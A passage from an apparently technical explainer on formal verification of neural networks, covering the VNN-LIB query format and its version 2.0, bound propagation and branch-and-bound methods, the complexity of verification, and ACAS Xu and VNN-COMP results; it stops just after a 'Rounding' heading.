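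Even a constant factor can matter if it applies to only part of the system. Possible states that differ in the time until loss of vertical separation get their scores from different networks, so enlarging one network's scores gives its states more influence over the total. The deductions that ACAS Xu makes from some scores during flight are also set for a particular scale, so if all the scores were ten times larger, the same deduction would have a tenth of the effect.

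Leino and colleagues' other example supports their position better. A program runs a CIFAR-100 classifier on several samples, collects the classes that appear among the top k for any sample, and picks the one with the highest average score. The final choice depends on raw values, but if the network's five highest classes always share a superclass and k is at most 5, every candidate belongs to the superclass of the top prediction for some sample. The winner therefore does too, whatever the averages are. The order excludes the unacceptable choices before the program compares averages, whereas in ACAS Xu all five advisories remain candidates.

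### Turning a property into a query

A verifier looks for counterexamples, so its user describes the violation. The query combines the precondition with the negation of the postcondition:

Is there an x such that P(x) ∧ ¬Q(f(x))?

If no such input exists, the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds. Any such input is a counterexample. In VNN-COMP result tables, "unsat" therefore means that a tool proved the property, and "sat" means that it refuted it.

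Negation works as before, except that a verifier must account for ties, so yᵢ < yⱼ becomes yⱼ ≤ yᵢ. "Class 0 is not first" has the negation

y₁ ≤ y₀ ∧ y₂ ≤ y₀ ∧ y₃ ≤ y₀ ∧ y₄ ≤ y₀,

which is a single conjunction. "Class 0 is first" has the negation

y₀ ≤ y₁ ∨ y₀ ≤ y₂ ∨ y₀ ≤ y₃ ∨ y₀ ≤ y₄,

with four alternatives, all of which the verifier must rule out. For linear programs that search for suitable scores, "first" was the easier of the two. Local robustness for a classifier with 100 classes gives 99 alternatives, one for each wrong class.

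Verifiers usually read queries in a text format called VNN-LIB, together with a separate file that contains the network. Operators come before the quantities they apply to, so `(<= Y1 Y0)` means y₁ ≤ y₀. In version 1.0, as Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, names that begin with X stand for inputs and names that begin with Y for outputs. All assertions must hold together. Without the lines that set the input ranges, the query for "class 0 is not first" is

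```
(assert (<= Y1 Y0))
(assert (<= Y2 Y0))
(assert (<= Y3 Y0))
(assert (<= Y4 Y0))
```

and the query for "class 0 is first" is

```
(assert (or (<= Y0 Y1) (<= Y0 Y2)
            (<= Y0 Y3) (<= Y0 Y4)))
```

The ACAS Xu networks in VNN-COMP keep their original sign, so for them the two sides of each comparison change places.

The competition expects an "or" of conjunctions, and equivalent properties can differ enormously in length in that form. Written as a single constraint, the CIFAR-100 superclass rule joins 20 conjunctions of 475 comparisons each with "or". Its negation requires one failed comparison from each conjunction, which gives 475²⁰ combinations, or about 10⁵³. With a separate constraint for each superclass, a violation means that one of the superclass's five members ranks first and one of the 475 comparisons fails. That gives 2,375 alternatives per superclass and 47,500 in all.

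Replacing `<=` with `<` in the first query would weaken the property. An "unsat" result would then prove only that class 0 never scores strictly higher than every other class, so it could still tie for the highest score on some inputs. For example, a ReLU network can compute the scores y₀ = −|x| and y₁ = 0 exactly, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Class 0 never scores higher than class 1, so the query with `<` is unsatisfiable, but the two classes tie at x = 0, which is a counterexample for the query with `<=`.

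Computed scores are not exact, so near-ties also cause disputes over whether a counterexample is genuine. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that met the query within a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that a query with no solution may gain one when its inequalities are loosened. One tool could then prove the property and another refute it, with both counted as correct. Since 2026, the input must meet its constraints exactly. If the output misses its constraints by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still receives full points, but its answer does not count against tools that proved the property. The effect of this tolerance depends on the scale of the scores, since multiplying them all by 1,000 would preserve every ranking but leave fewer outputs within the tolerance.

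### What VNN-LIB 2.0 changes

Daggitt (2025) announced the format's new version in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* on 14 December 2025. Roy and colleagues list four problems with version 1.0. It had no formal syntax, so verifiers accepted incompatible variants. It had no formal semantics, so nobody could prove that a verifier checked the intended property. It did not let users specify the number type, and it assumed one network with one input and one output.

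Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB has a formal grammar and defines a query mathematically as the question of whether inputs exist that make every assertion true for the given networks. Its developers also wrote the whole definition in Agda, a language for machine-checked proofs, to confirm that it is consistent. The meaning of a query still depends on ONNX, the usual file format for networks, which has no formal semantics. Roy and colleagues therefore list what a network format must define and build VNN-LIB on that list. A new edition of ONNX then does not require a new edition of VNN-LIB, but ONNX still lacks formal semantics.

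Users must now declare a number type, such as `float32` for 32-bit floating-point numbers. The special type `real` lets a verifier treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, as many verifiers already did implicitly. A user who chooses `real` accepts that the result may not hold when the network runs on a computer.

The ability to query several networks, or several copies of one, adds the most expressiveness. Users of version 1.0 first had to merge the copies into a single network, so they verified a different file from the one in use, and the verifier could not share calculations between copies. The fairness query below, which omits the version line and input ranges, concerns a loan network with three inputs, the last of them sensitive, and two scores, refuse (0) and grant (1).

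```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [3])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [3])
  (declare-output V real [2]))
(assert (== X[0] U[0]))
(assert (== X[1] U[1]))
(assert (< Y[0] Y[1]))
(assert (<= V[1] V[0]))
```

A solution is a pair of applicants with the same non-sensitive features, where the first gets the loan and the second does not. The query counts a tie as a refusal. One comparison has to be strict, because if both used `<=`, any applicant whose two scores were equal would form a counterexample with an identical copy of themselves. A verifier that cannot handle `<` can use `<=` instead. Its proofs are still valid, since every solution of the strict query also solves the relaxed one, but its counterexamples may be false.

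Monotonicity and global robustness fit the same pattern. A second declaration, `isomorphic-to`, covers networks with the same structure but different weights. Roy and colleagues intend it for comparing a network with a retrained or compressed version, and it also suits comparing a network before and after a repair that changes only its weights. The user could check for side effects of the repair by asking whether the two versions classify any input outside the repaired region differently.

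Version 2.0 also lets users declare a value computed in a hidden layer and constrain it like an output, for instance to apply a safety requirement only when a particular neuron is active. Networks may have several inputs, such as an image with accompanying data, and several outputs.

Ladner and colleagues also list linear arithmetic among the gains, whereas Roy and colleagues say that version 1.0 already had the same arithmetic operations and comparisons. Version 1.0 had no formal syntax, so what a user could write depended on the verifier, which may explain the disagreement. The designers of one VNN-COMP benchmark wanted to keep a taxiing aircraft's controller close to a linear function of its input. They said the format forced them to add connections that copied the input to the output. Another group needed sines and cosines for the physics of a power grid and built them into the network.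 That group would still need this workaround in version 2.0, whose grammar has addition, subtraction and multiplication but no trigonometric functions.

Version 2.0 has no notation for derivatives, although Roy and colleagues have received a proposal to add it. A query can still express some gradient constraints by comparing two copies of the network. For a ReLU network on a box of inputs, ∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ ≥ 0 wherever the derivative exists if and only if raising xⱼ alone never lowers yᵢ. Similarly, the derivative stays between −L and L if and only if changing xⱼ alone by d changes yᵢ by at most L·|d|.

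### Adoption by verifiers

VNN-COMP 2026, held in July, was the first large test of the new format. All 24 benchmarks in the main track came in both the old format and version 2.0, so a tool could take part without supporting the new one. Ladner and colleagues report that tools handled most of the new files and used the old ones when a new file contained a construct they did not support. The main track therefore provides little evidence about the new kinds of property.

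Four benchmarks, containing 200 of the 3,618 problems, existed only in version 2.0. Two of them use ACAS Xu networks and, judging by their names, concern monotonicity and pairs of networks with the same structure. All four were in the extended track, meaning fewer than half of the participants had voted to include them in the main track.

The extended track had six benchmarks, each worth at most 100 points, and six of the 13 tools appear in its results. α,β-CROWN scored 600, so no tool beat it on any benchmark. Vibecheck scored 574, PyRAT 478 and NNV 271. Only two of the six benchmarks had a version 1.0 file, so these four tools must each have earned points on queries that required version 2.0. CORA earned its 158 points on the two ACAS Xu benchmarks, the only ones in the track that its developers list. At least five tools can therefore answer some of the new queries. The scores are relative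 to the best tool on each benchmark and do not measure how many problems any tool solved.

Support varied among other tools. PyRAT's developers extended the tool to handle queries with several inputs and networks. SobolBox accepted only version 1.0. Agate read version 2.0 but did not support strict inequalities, so it could not have read the fairness query above.

A verifier can also conform to the new standard without handling relational properties. The standard defines a command that reports a tool's capabilities, and a tool may declare that it accepts only one network per query. Roy and colleagues included this option so that developers could adopt the format before supporting its harder features. Daggitt describes the basic upgrade as adding a ready-made parser, adapting the code that reads the property, and supporting the new commands. None of these steps enables a verifier to reason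 about two networks at once. VNN-LIB installs each registered verifier, runs the command and records the output in a public database, so users can check whether a tool supports the kind of property they need.

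## How a verifier proves or refutes an ordering constraint

To prove the constraint y₀ < y₁, a verifier can compute an upper bound on y₀ − y₁ over the precondition's whole region and check that it is below zero. To refute the constraint, the verifier needs a counterexample, which is a single input in that region at which y₀ − y₁ is zero or positive. The upper bound is sound but usually higher than the true maximum, so a bound of zero or more neither proves nor refutes the constraint, and verifiers spend most of their effort tightening the bound.

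### Bounding the difference of two scores

Bounding each score separately and comparing the two ranges can fail to prove an ordering that holds for every input, because it ignores how the scores vary together. Suppose the last hidden layer has one neuron, whose value h lies between 0 and 10, and the scores are y₀ = h and y₁ = h + 1. Then y₀ − y₁ is −1 at every input. But y₀ ranges from 0 to 10 and y₁ from 1 to 11, so comparing the ranges cannot rule out y₀ = 10 and y₁ = 1 at the same input.

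The output layer is linear, so the difference of two scores is linear too. If yᵢ = wᵢ·h + bᵢ, where h now stands for all the values in the last hidden layer, then

y₀ − y₁ = (w₀ − w₁)·h + (b₀ − b₁).

A verifier can therefore replace the output layer with one that computes the difference directly. In the example, the new weight is 1 − 1 = 0 and the new bias is −1, so h cancels before the verifier computes any bounds.

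*The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes a program that does this for any number of comparisons. Luna stores the comparisons as rows of a matrix C and appends C to the network as one more linear layer, which introduces no approximation. "Clear of conflict is first" needs four rows, one for each turn. Each row's bound must be strictly below zero, because a bound of zero allows a tie.

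Folding the comparison into the last layer preserves only what the scores share in that layer. The bounds can still fail to capture how neurons in earlier layers depend on each other, as a small network shows.

### Interval bounds

The network has one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons,

p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(x − 0.5).

The network's scores are y₀ = p − q and y₁ = 0.6, and the property is y₀ < y₁. The score y₀ is zero for negative x, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and stays there. The true maximum of y₀ − y₁ is therefore −0.1, so the property holds.

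Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer. To find the upper limit of a weighted sum, it uses the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight. Applying ReLU to both limits then gives the range of the neuron's output.

Here p lies between 0 and 1. The input to q's ReLU lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so q lies between 0 and 0.5. The folded difference is p − q − 0.6, so its upper bound is 1 − 0 − 0.6 = 0.4. This bound fails to prove the constraint because it combines p = 1, which requires x = 1, with q = 0, which requires x ≤ 0.5.

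### Linear relaxation

A tighter method bounds each neuron with linear functions of its input instead of fixed numbers, so that shared dependence on x can still cancel. Let z be the input to a ReLU and let l and u be its lower and upper limits. If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is linear over the whole range and needs no approximation. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

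for any slope α from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin and stays below the graph whichever slope the verifier picks.

To bound an expression from above, the verifier substitutes the upper line for each neuron with a positive coefficient and the lower line for each neuron with a negative one. In p − q − 0.6, this means p ≤ (x + 1)/2 and q ≥ α(x − 0.5), which gives

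y₀ − y₁ ≤ (0.5 − α)x + 0.5α − 0.1.

With α = 0, the right-hand side has a maximum of 0.4 at x = 1, which is no better than the interval bound. With α = 1, the maximum is 0.9 at x = −1. With α = 0.5, the x terms cancel and the right-hand side is 0.15 everywhere. No other slope gives a lower maximum, since the maximum is 0.4 − 0.5α when α < 0.5 and 1.5α − 0.6 when α > 0.5.

Deeper networks need the same substitution at every layer. CROWN, or equivalently DeepPoly, starts from the rows of C and works backwards until only the network's inputs remain. It then sets each input to whichever end of its range makes the expression largest. CROWN chooses the lower slopes by a fixed rule, whereas α-CROWN adjusts them by gradient descent to tighten the final bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop adjusting at any time without losing soundness.

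The lines also depend on l and u, so the verifier first needs narrow ranges for the hidden neurons. Luna begins by using intervals to identify the neurons that cannot change state. It then runs a backward pass for each layer that still has unstable neurons before bounding the output. Narrower ranges bring the upper line closer to the ReLU and may show that more neurons are stable.

An experiment by Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, shows how much the hidden ranges matter. They divided networks between two graphics processors and, to limit communication, used intervals for the hidden neurons inside the divided parts. On competition networks for recognising handwritten digits, the output bounds moved by less than 10⁻⁷ in the smallest network, but by up to 5.6 and then up to 792 in deeper ones. The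 bounds remained sound, but an error of several hundred would make them useless for comparing most scores.

In the small example, adjusting the slope further cannot help. At x = 0.5, the real p is 0.5, but the relaxation allows p = 0.75 and q = 0, which makes the difference 0.15. Any method that replaces each ReLU separately with the region between its lower and upper lines must allow this point, so proving the property requires dividing the problem.

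### Branch and bound

A split on p creates two cases that together cover all inputs. If p is inactive, then x ≤ 0 and p = 0. The input to q's ReLU is at most −0.5, so q = 0 as well, and y₀ − y₁ = −0.6. If p is active, then x ≥ 0 and p = x exactly. Only q needs a relaxation, and

y₀ − y₁ ≤ x − α(x − 0.5) − 0.6,

which is at most 0.4 − 0.5α for x between 0 and 1. With α = 1, the bound is −0.1. Both bounds are below zero, so the property holds for every x from −1 to 1.

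| Method | Inputs covered | Upper bound on y₀ − y₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 0.4 |
| Linear relaxation, α = 0 | −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 0.4 |
| Linear relaxation, α = 0.5 (the best slope) | −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 0.15 |
| After the split, p inactive | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | −0.6 |
| After the split, p active, α = 1 | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | −0.1 |

The verifier has to choose the slope again after the split, because keeping α = 0.5 would leave the bound for the active case at 0.15. The choice of neuron also matters. Splitting on q at x = 0.5 gives a bound of −0.1 in both cases with no slope to adjust, because q is then exact and p needs only its upper line.

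Intervals can also prove the property, but less efficiently, because the input range must be halved repeatedly, into ten pieces in all. Even from x = 0.5 to x = 1, where both ReLUs are active, intervals give a bound of 0.4 because they treat p and q as unrelated.

Branch and bound applies this procedure to any network. The verifier keeps a list of subproblems, which at first contains only the original problem. It takes one, computes a bound, and discards the subproblem if the bound is below zero. Otherwise it looks for a counterexample, typically by running the network at the input where the relaxed expression is largest. If the network satisfies the property at that input, the verifier splits the subproblem and adds both parts to the list. If the list becomes empty, the property holds.

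Changing y₁ from 0.6 to 0.4 makes the property false. With α = 0, the relaxed expression is largest at x = 1, where the network returns y₀ = 0.5. That exceeds 0.4, so x = 1 is a counterexample and the verifier can stop. x = 1 was also the candidate when y₁ was 0.6, but the property held there.

In the worst case, k unstable ReLUs lead to 2ᵏ subproblems, each with every ReLU fixed. The network is linear in each subproblem, so a linear program can solve it exactly. The procedure is therefore complete, given enough time, whereas bounds alone are sound but incomplete.

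A verifier can split the ranges of the inputs instead of the states of the ReLUs. With one input and one hidden layer, the two methods are nearly equivalent. In a deep network, fixing a ReLU's state restricts the inputs to a region that need not be a box, but the last step of CROWN maximises over a box. A linear program could handle the extra restriction, but solving one for every subproblem is slow.

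β-CROWN adds the restriction to the bound itself. Suppose q is inactive, so 0.5 − x ≥ 0 and the upper line for p is (x + 1)/3. Maximising (x + 1)/3 − 0.6 over the original box from −1 to 1 gives about 0.07, at an x that the restriction rules out. For any β ≥ 0, adding β(0.5 − x) keeps the bound valid because the added term is never negative where the restriction holds. With β = 1/3, x cancels and the bound falls to −0.1. The verifier can adjust β by gradient descent along with the slopes.

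### Reluplex and integer programming

Before bounds of this kind became standard, exact verifiers encoded the network and the negated property as one system of constraints and searched for a solution. Reluplex does this by extending simplex, an algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a set of linear equations true while it adjusts variables that are outside their allowed ranges. Reluplex represents each ReLU with two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function.

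Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose hidden neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) and whose output is their sum. The query asks whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at zero, and the search then goes as follows:

1. The output is too small, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The output must equal the sum of the two neurons, so Reluplex raises the output variable of ReLU(x) to 0.5.
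3. That neuron's input variable is still zero, which contradicts the ReLU, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5 too.
4. The neuron's input must equal x, so x becomes 0.5.
5. The input variable of ReLU(−x) must equal −x, so it becomes −0.5. Its output is already zero, as it should be.

Every constraint now holds, so x = 0.5 satisfies the query, and no split was needed. A query has no solution when some variable is outside its range and no variable in its equation can change to bring it back into range.

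Corrections can also repeat in a loop, so Reluplex splits a ReLU into its two cases after correcting it five times. It also tightens the ranges of the variables, which often fixes other ReLUs as active or inactive. Katz and colleagues report that after splitting about 10% of the ReLUs, the rest were often all fixed. When the tightened limits for a variable contradict each other, Reluplex traces the contradiction to the split that caused it. If the fifth of eight nested splits caused the contradiction, Reluplex can undo the three later ones at once.

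Mixed-integer programming describes each ReLU with a variable b that must be 0 or 1. For y = ReLU(z) and l ≤ z ≤ u, with l < 0 < u, the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ub, y ≤ z − l(1 − b).

The constraints force y = z when b = 1 and y = 0 when b = 0. A general-purpose solver first lets b take any value between 0 and 1, solves the resulting linear program, and then branches on b. Eliminating the fractional b from the constraints gives y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the same upper line as before. Integer programming is therefore also a form of branch and bound, with a linear program at each step.

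The method's speed depends on the limits l and u. Katz and colleagues used a single very large constant in their encoding instead of calculated limits. If l = −1000 and u = 1000, the upper line for p in the small example allows p = 500 at x = 0, compared with 0.5 for the true limits. The researchers tested several solvers on eight simple queries about ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex answered all eight, while the commercial solver Gurobi answered three and timed out whenever it had to branch. The loose encoding may explain part of that gap. All eight queries had solutions, so the comparison measures how fast the solvers find inputs, not how fast they prove properties.

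### What "or" costs

To prove "clear of conflict is first", a verifier must show that four differences are negative, and it can bound each one independently. "Clear of conflict is not first" requires at least one of four differences to be negative at each input, and which one can vary between inputs. Luna treats each alternative in a disjunction as a separate branch and succeeds if any branch is satisfied. This is sound, but it cannot prove properties for which different alternatives hold at different inputs.

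Consider x between −1 and 1 with the scores

y₀ = 0, y₁ = 0.1 + x, y₂ = 0.1 − x

and the postcondition y₀ < y₁ ∨ y₀ < y₂. The larger of y₁ and y₂ is always at least 0.1, so the property holds. But y₀ < y₁ is false for x ≤ −0.1, and y₀ < y₂ is false for x ≥ 0.1. The exact maximum of each difference is 0.9, so tighter bounds cannot help. Splitting ReLUs cannot help either, because these scores do not depend on any.

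Splitting the input at x = 0 works because y₂ is at least 0.1 on the left half and y₁ is at least 0.1 on the right. A verifier can also bound an average of the differences y₀ − y₁ and y₀ − y₂. If the average is negative at some input, at least one of the differences is negative there. In this example, x cancels and the average is −0.1 everywhere.

A verifier can find suitable weights for the average automatically if the disjunction becomes part of the network. As in Bollig's example of a network that computes a maximum, max(y₁, y₂) = ReLU(y₁ − y₂) + y₂. The postcondition then requires y₀ − max(y₁, y₂) to be negative, which is a single difference. Replacing the new ReLU with its lower line gives

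max(y₁, y₂) ≥ αy₁ + (1 − α)y₂.

The slope α is the weight on y₁, so when α-CROWN optimizes the slope, it is also looking for a good weighted average of y₁ and y₂. If no single average works for the whole region, the verifier can split the ReLU that computes the maximum of y₁ and y₂, which separates the inputs where y₁ is higher from those where y₂ is higher. With four turns, the verifier needs three of these pairwise maxima.

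For the exact methods, by contrast, "not first" is easier to check than "first", because these methods search for a violation. The negation of "not first" is a single conjunction, which takes one query, whereas the negation of "first" gives the solver four alternatives to rule out.

### Why verification is NP-complete

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a property is NP-complete, even if the constraints on the inputs and outputs are conjunctions of linear inequalities. The ReLUs make the problem hard. Katz and colleagues prove hardness by encoding a logic problem called 3-SAT as a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true. Each statement is a true/false variable or its negation, and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of the variables satisfies all the clauses.

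Each variable becomes an input with the value 0 or 1, and negation becomes 1 − x. For a clause whose statements have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one statement is true and 0 if none is. The network's output is the sum over all n clauses. It reaches n exactly when the assignment satisfies the whole formula, so a fast verifier would solve 3-SAT quickly.

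The inputs of a real network can also take values between 0 and 1. To exclude these, the original proof adds the quantity ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for each input, where ε is a small positive number, and requires it to lie between 0 and ε. But this quantity is zero in the middle of the range, so x = ½ is still allowed. If every input is ½, the values of the three statements in each clause add up to 1.5, and every clause counts as satisfied even if the formula has no solution. Requiring the quantity to equal ε exactly fixes this, because for x between 0 and 1 it equals ε only at x = 0 and x = 1.

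*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repairs this part of the proof and fixes another flaw. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing a counterexample and running the network on it. This works only if some counterexample has a reasonably short description, which they had not shown. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLUs are active and solve a linear program for the input. A linear program that has a solution always has a short one, so if a counterexample exists, a short one does too. Their method also makes verification possible in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

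Sälzer and Lange prove that the verification problem remains NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that deciding whether the output of such a network stays below a threshold is hard for any threshold and any input region with an interior. A verifier can put a comparison of two scores in this form by changing the last layer to output their difference.

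The number of inputs affects how long verification takes. A network with d inputs and n neurons in each of its k hidden layers has at most on the order of nᵏᵈ linear regions. For ACAS Xu this is about 50³⁰, or 10⁵¹, which is far fewer than the 10⁹⁰ activation patterns that 300 ReLUs could form but still too many to list. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that listing the regions is essentially the best method in the worst case. Their proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture which implies that 3-SAT takes exponential time. They also show that verification is NP-hard for a network with a single input if its depth can grow.

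Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, tests mathematically whether the slight irregularity of real weights makes verification easier than it is for constructed networks like the one for 3-SAT, which have very regular weights. The construction uses four ReLUs per clause, and the network's maximum output is one third of the largest number of clauses that any assignment can satisfy. In each formula, either some assignment satisfies every clause or every assignment fails at least a tenth of them.

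The gap between the two kinds therefore grows in proportion to the number of clauses m. Random noise of about 0.0005 on every weight and bias also shifts the output in proportion to m, but by less. The probability that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8). An exact verifier that was fast on average over the noise, for every starting network, would give a fast randomised algorithm for 3-SAT, which most computer scientists consider impossible. The theorem rules out a general guarantee of speed, but Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are usually hard to verify. A verifier's speed on a particular network still has to be measured.

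### How current tools combine the steps

α,β-CROWN first tries to prove the property with α-CROWN alone and turns to branch and bound with β-CROWN if the bounds are too loose. Because its bounds require only matrix multiplications, a graphics processor can handle thousands of subproblems at once. It can also derive extra constraints from the combinations of ReLU states it has already ruled out. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that during branch and bound, the adjustable slopes take up more memory than the network's weights. Storing the weights in parts on two processors reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks and left the bounds identical to the last digit.

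Other tools organise the search differently. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, also uses bounds and branch and bound. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, version 2.0 adds up the amounts by which an assignment violates the ReLU constraints and tries to reduce the total to zero. NeuralSAT records each combination of ReLU states that it finds to be impossible and skips every later subproblem that contains it, a technique borrowed from solvers for logical formulas.

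The order in which a tool visits subproblems matters most when the property is false, because a single counterexample ends the search. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) rank subproblems by how likely they are to contain a counterexample. Their tool, Oliva, favours subproblems with worse bounds and more fixed ReLUs, since fixing ReLUs reduces the approximation that can cause false alarms. One version always takes the most promising subproblem, while another sometimes picks a less promising one, especially early on, in case the ranking is misleading.

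On 690 problems with image classifiers, Oliva was up to 25 times as fast as existing tools on one data set and up to 80 times as fast on the other. The gains were greatest for false properties. If a property is true, the verifier has to prove every subproblem, so checking them in a better order saves little time.

A verifier can prove true properties faster by computing fewer bounds. Standard branch and bound fixes one ReLU at a time and computes a bound after each step, but most of the early bounds on a path fail to prove the property. Ren and colleagues fix several ReLUs at once, then search back for the earliest point on the path where the bound succeeds. They stop there because each extra split creates another subproblem to prove. Across five networks, their method reduced average verification time by 17–30%.

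The search assumes that bounds improve as the verifier fixes more ReLUs. α,β-CROWN does not guarantee this, because it chooses new slopes after each split and the new ones may be worse. Ren and colleagues found that in four of the five networks they checked, the bound never got worse along at least 97% of the paths, but in the fifth this held for only 72%. When the bound did get worse, it usually recovered at the next split.

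## What verification has found and what a proof leaves uncovered

In 2017, Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check 171 pairings of an ACAS Xu network with a property. Reluplex proved that the property held in 130 of them, found that it failed in 36, and timed out on the other five.

| Property | Proved | Refuted | Timed out | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 2.7 hours |
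| 2 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 38 minutes |
| 3 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 5 minutes |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 hours |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 hours |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 hours |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 28 hours |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 hours |

The 166 answers took about ten days of computation. Properties 3 and 4, which forbid "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead, held on every network that Katz and colleagues checked. All but one of the failures concern property 2. 35 of 36 networks rank "clear of conflict" last for some input with a distant and much slower intruder. In the remaining failure, a network advises the wrong turn despite a large vertical separation (property 8). Both faults cause needless turns, which are less alarming than flying straight at an intruder.

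Papers on repair commonly state that 36 of the 45 networks violate at least one property and that nine comply. The 2017 results do not quite establish this. They contain 36 refuted network-property pairs, but N₂,₉, the network that fails property 8, is also one of the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues tested for property 2. So 36 networks had a known violation if N₂,₉ was the one that passed property 2, and 35 did otherwise. Reluplex also left five pairs undecided. The count also depends on which pairs were tested, because the nine networks for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" were exempt from property 2.

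### What current verifiers can settle

The annual competition uses the same networks but checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45, for a total of 186 problems. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that three tools solved all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 and refuting 47. Property 6, which took Reluplex 50 hours, now takes less than two minutes, and nnenum took less than two seconds on each of the first problems in the published list. Some of the speedup comes from hardware, since nnenum ran on 64 virtual processors and the other two tools used a graphics processor.

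Eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew. The main track had 2,699 problems across 16 benchmarks, each worth up to 100 points.

| Tool | Score, of 1,600 | Answers credited, of 2,699 | Wrong answers, with tolerance | ACAS Xu answers, of 186 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 0 | 186 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 17 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 2 | 185 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 20 | 183 |
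| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 19 | 110 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 0 | 186 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 437 | 161 |

α,β-CROWN answered 95% of the problems. All 124 that it left open concern image classifiers, 71 of them trained on CIFAR-100. But 1,080 of the 2,699 problems concern two sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters each, and without these its share falls to 92%. The designers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark had also removed problems that a quick bound could prove. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a verifier would succeed on someone else's network.

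The wrong answers matter because people rely on a verifier for its proofs. The organisers usually don't know the correct answer in advance, so a tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool produces a counterexample that the organisers accept. They scored the competition under two rules. The strict rule required a counterexample to violate the property when the organisers ran the network themselves, and they found 62 wrong answers. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, they found 495, the number in the table.

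Most of these come from SobolBox, which tests sampled inputs and whose developer describes its positive results as unsound. NNV includes a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. It reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, 19 of which were wrong under the tolerant rule.

Even a tool that uses a sound method can give wrong results if its code has a bug or handles rounding incorrectly. In one benchmark, the designers hid a counterexample in each of the 50 problems. NeuralSAT still reported 12 of them as proved and CORA 18, and the strict rule gave both tools points for these wrong results. Kaulen and colleagues plan to explore using known answers in scoring where they exist. In the longer term, they want to require each tool to output a proof when it reports that a property holds, so that a separate program could check it.

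The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. α,β-CROWN answered all 18 problems about it, though some of them allow only a single pixel to change. It proved only 125 of 200 robustness problems for two small vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU, and the benchmark's designers had discarded the easy cases. Size does affect memory use, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured a peak of about 27 GB when bounding one very wide network on a single graphics processor.

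How a network is written affects how hard it is to verify. The Relusplitter benchmark contains networks from earlier competitions, including ACAS Xu, rewritten to compute the same function with more unstable ReLUs. α,β-CROWN solved 171 of its 220 problems, while nnenum, which had solved every ordinary ACAS Xu problem, solved 24.

Few of these results concern ordering constraints other than "this class stays first". The 2025 competition had 25 benchmarks in both tracks, and the report describes 22 of them. Only ACAS Xu and the Relusplitter copies of it clearly have such constraints. Most of the others test whether a classifier keeps its decision or whether a value stays within a range. Within ACAS Xu, properties 5, 6, 9 and 10 specify which advisory must come first, and property 1 is a value bound. Excluding these leaves 137 problems, about 4% of the 3,448 in the competition, plus an unknown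 number of Relusplitter copies. All of them use networks with 300 ReLUs or rewritten versions of those networks. The competition provides good evidence that verifiers can handle "not first" and "not last" on small networks, but almost none that they can handle a rule like the CIFAR-100 superclass constraint on a large one.

### Rounding

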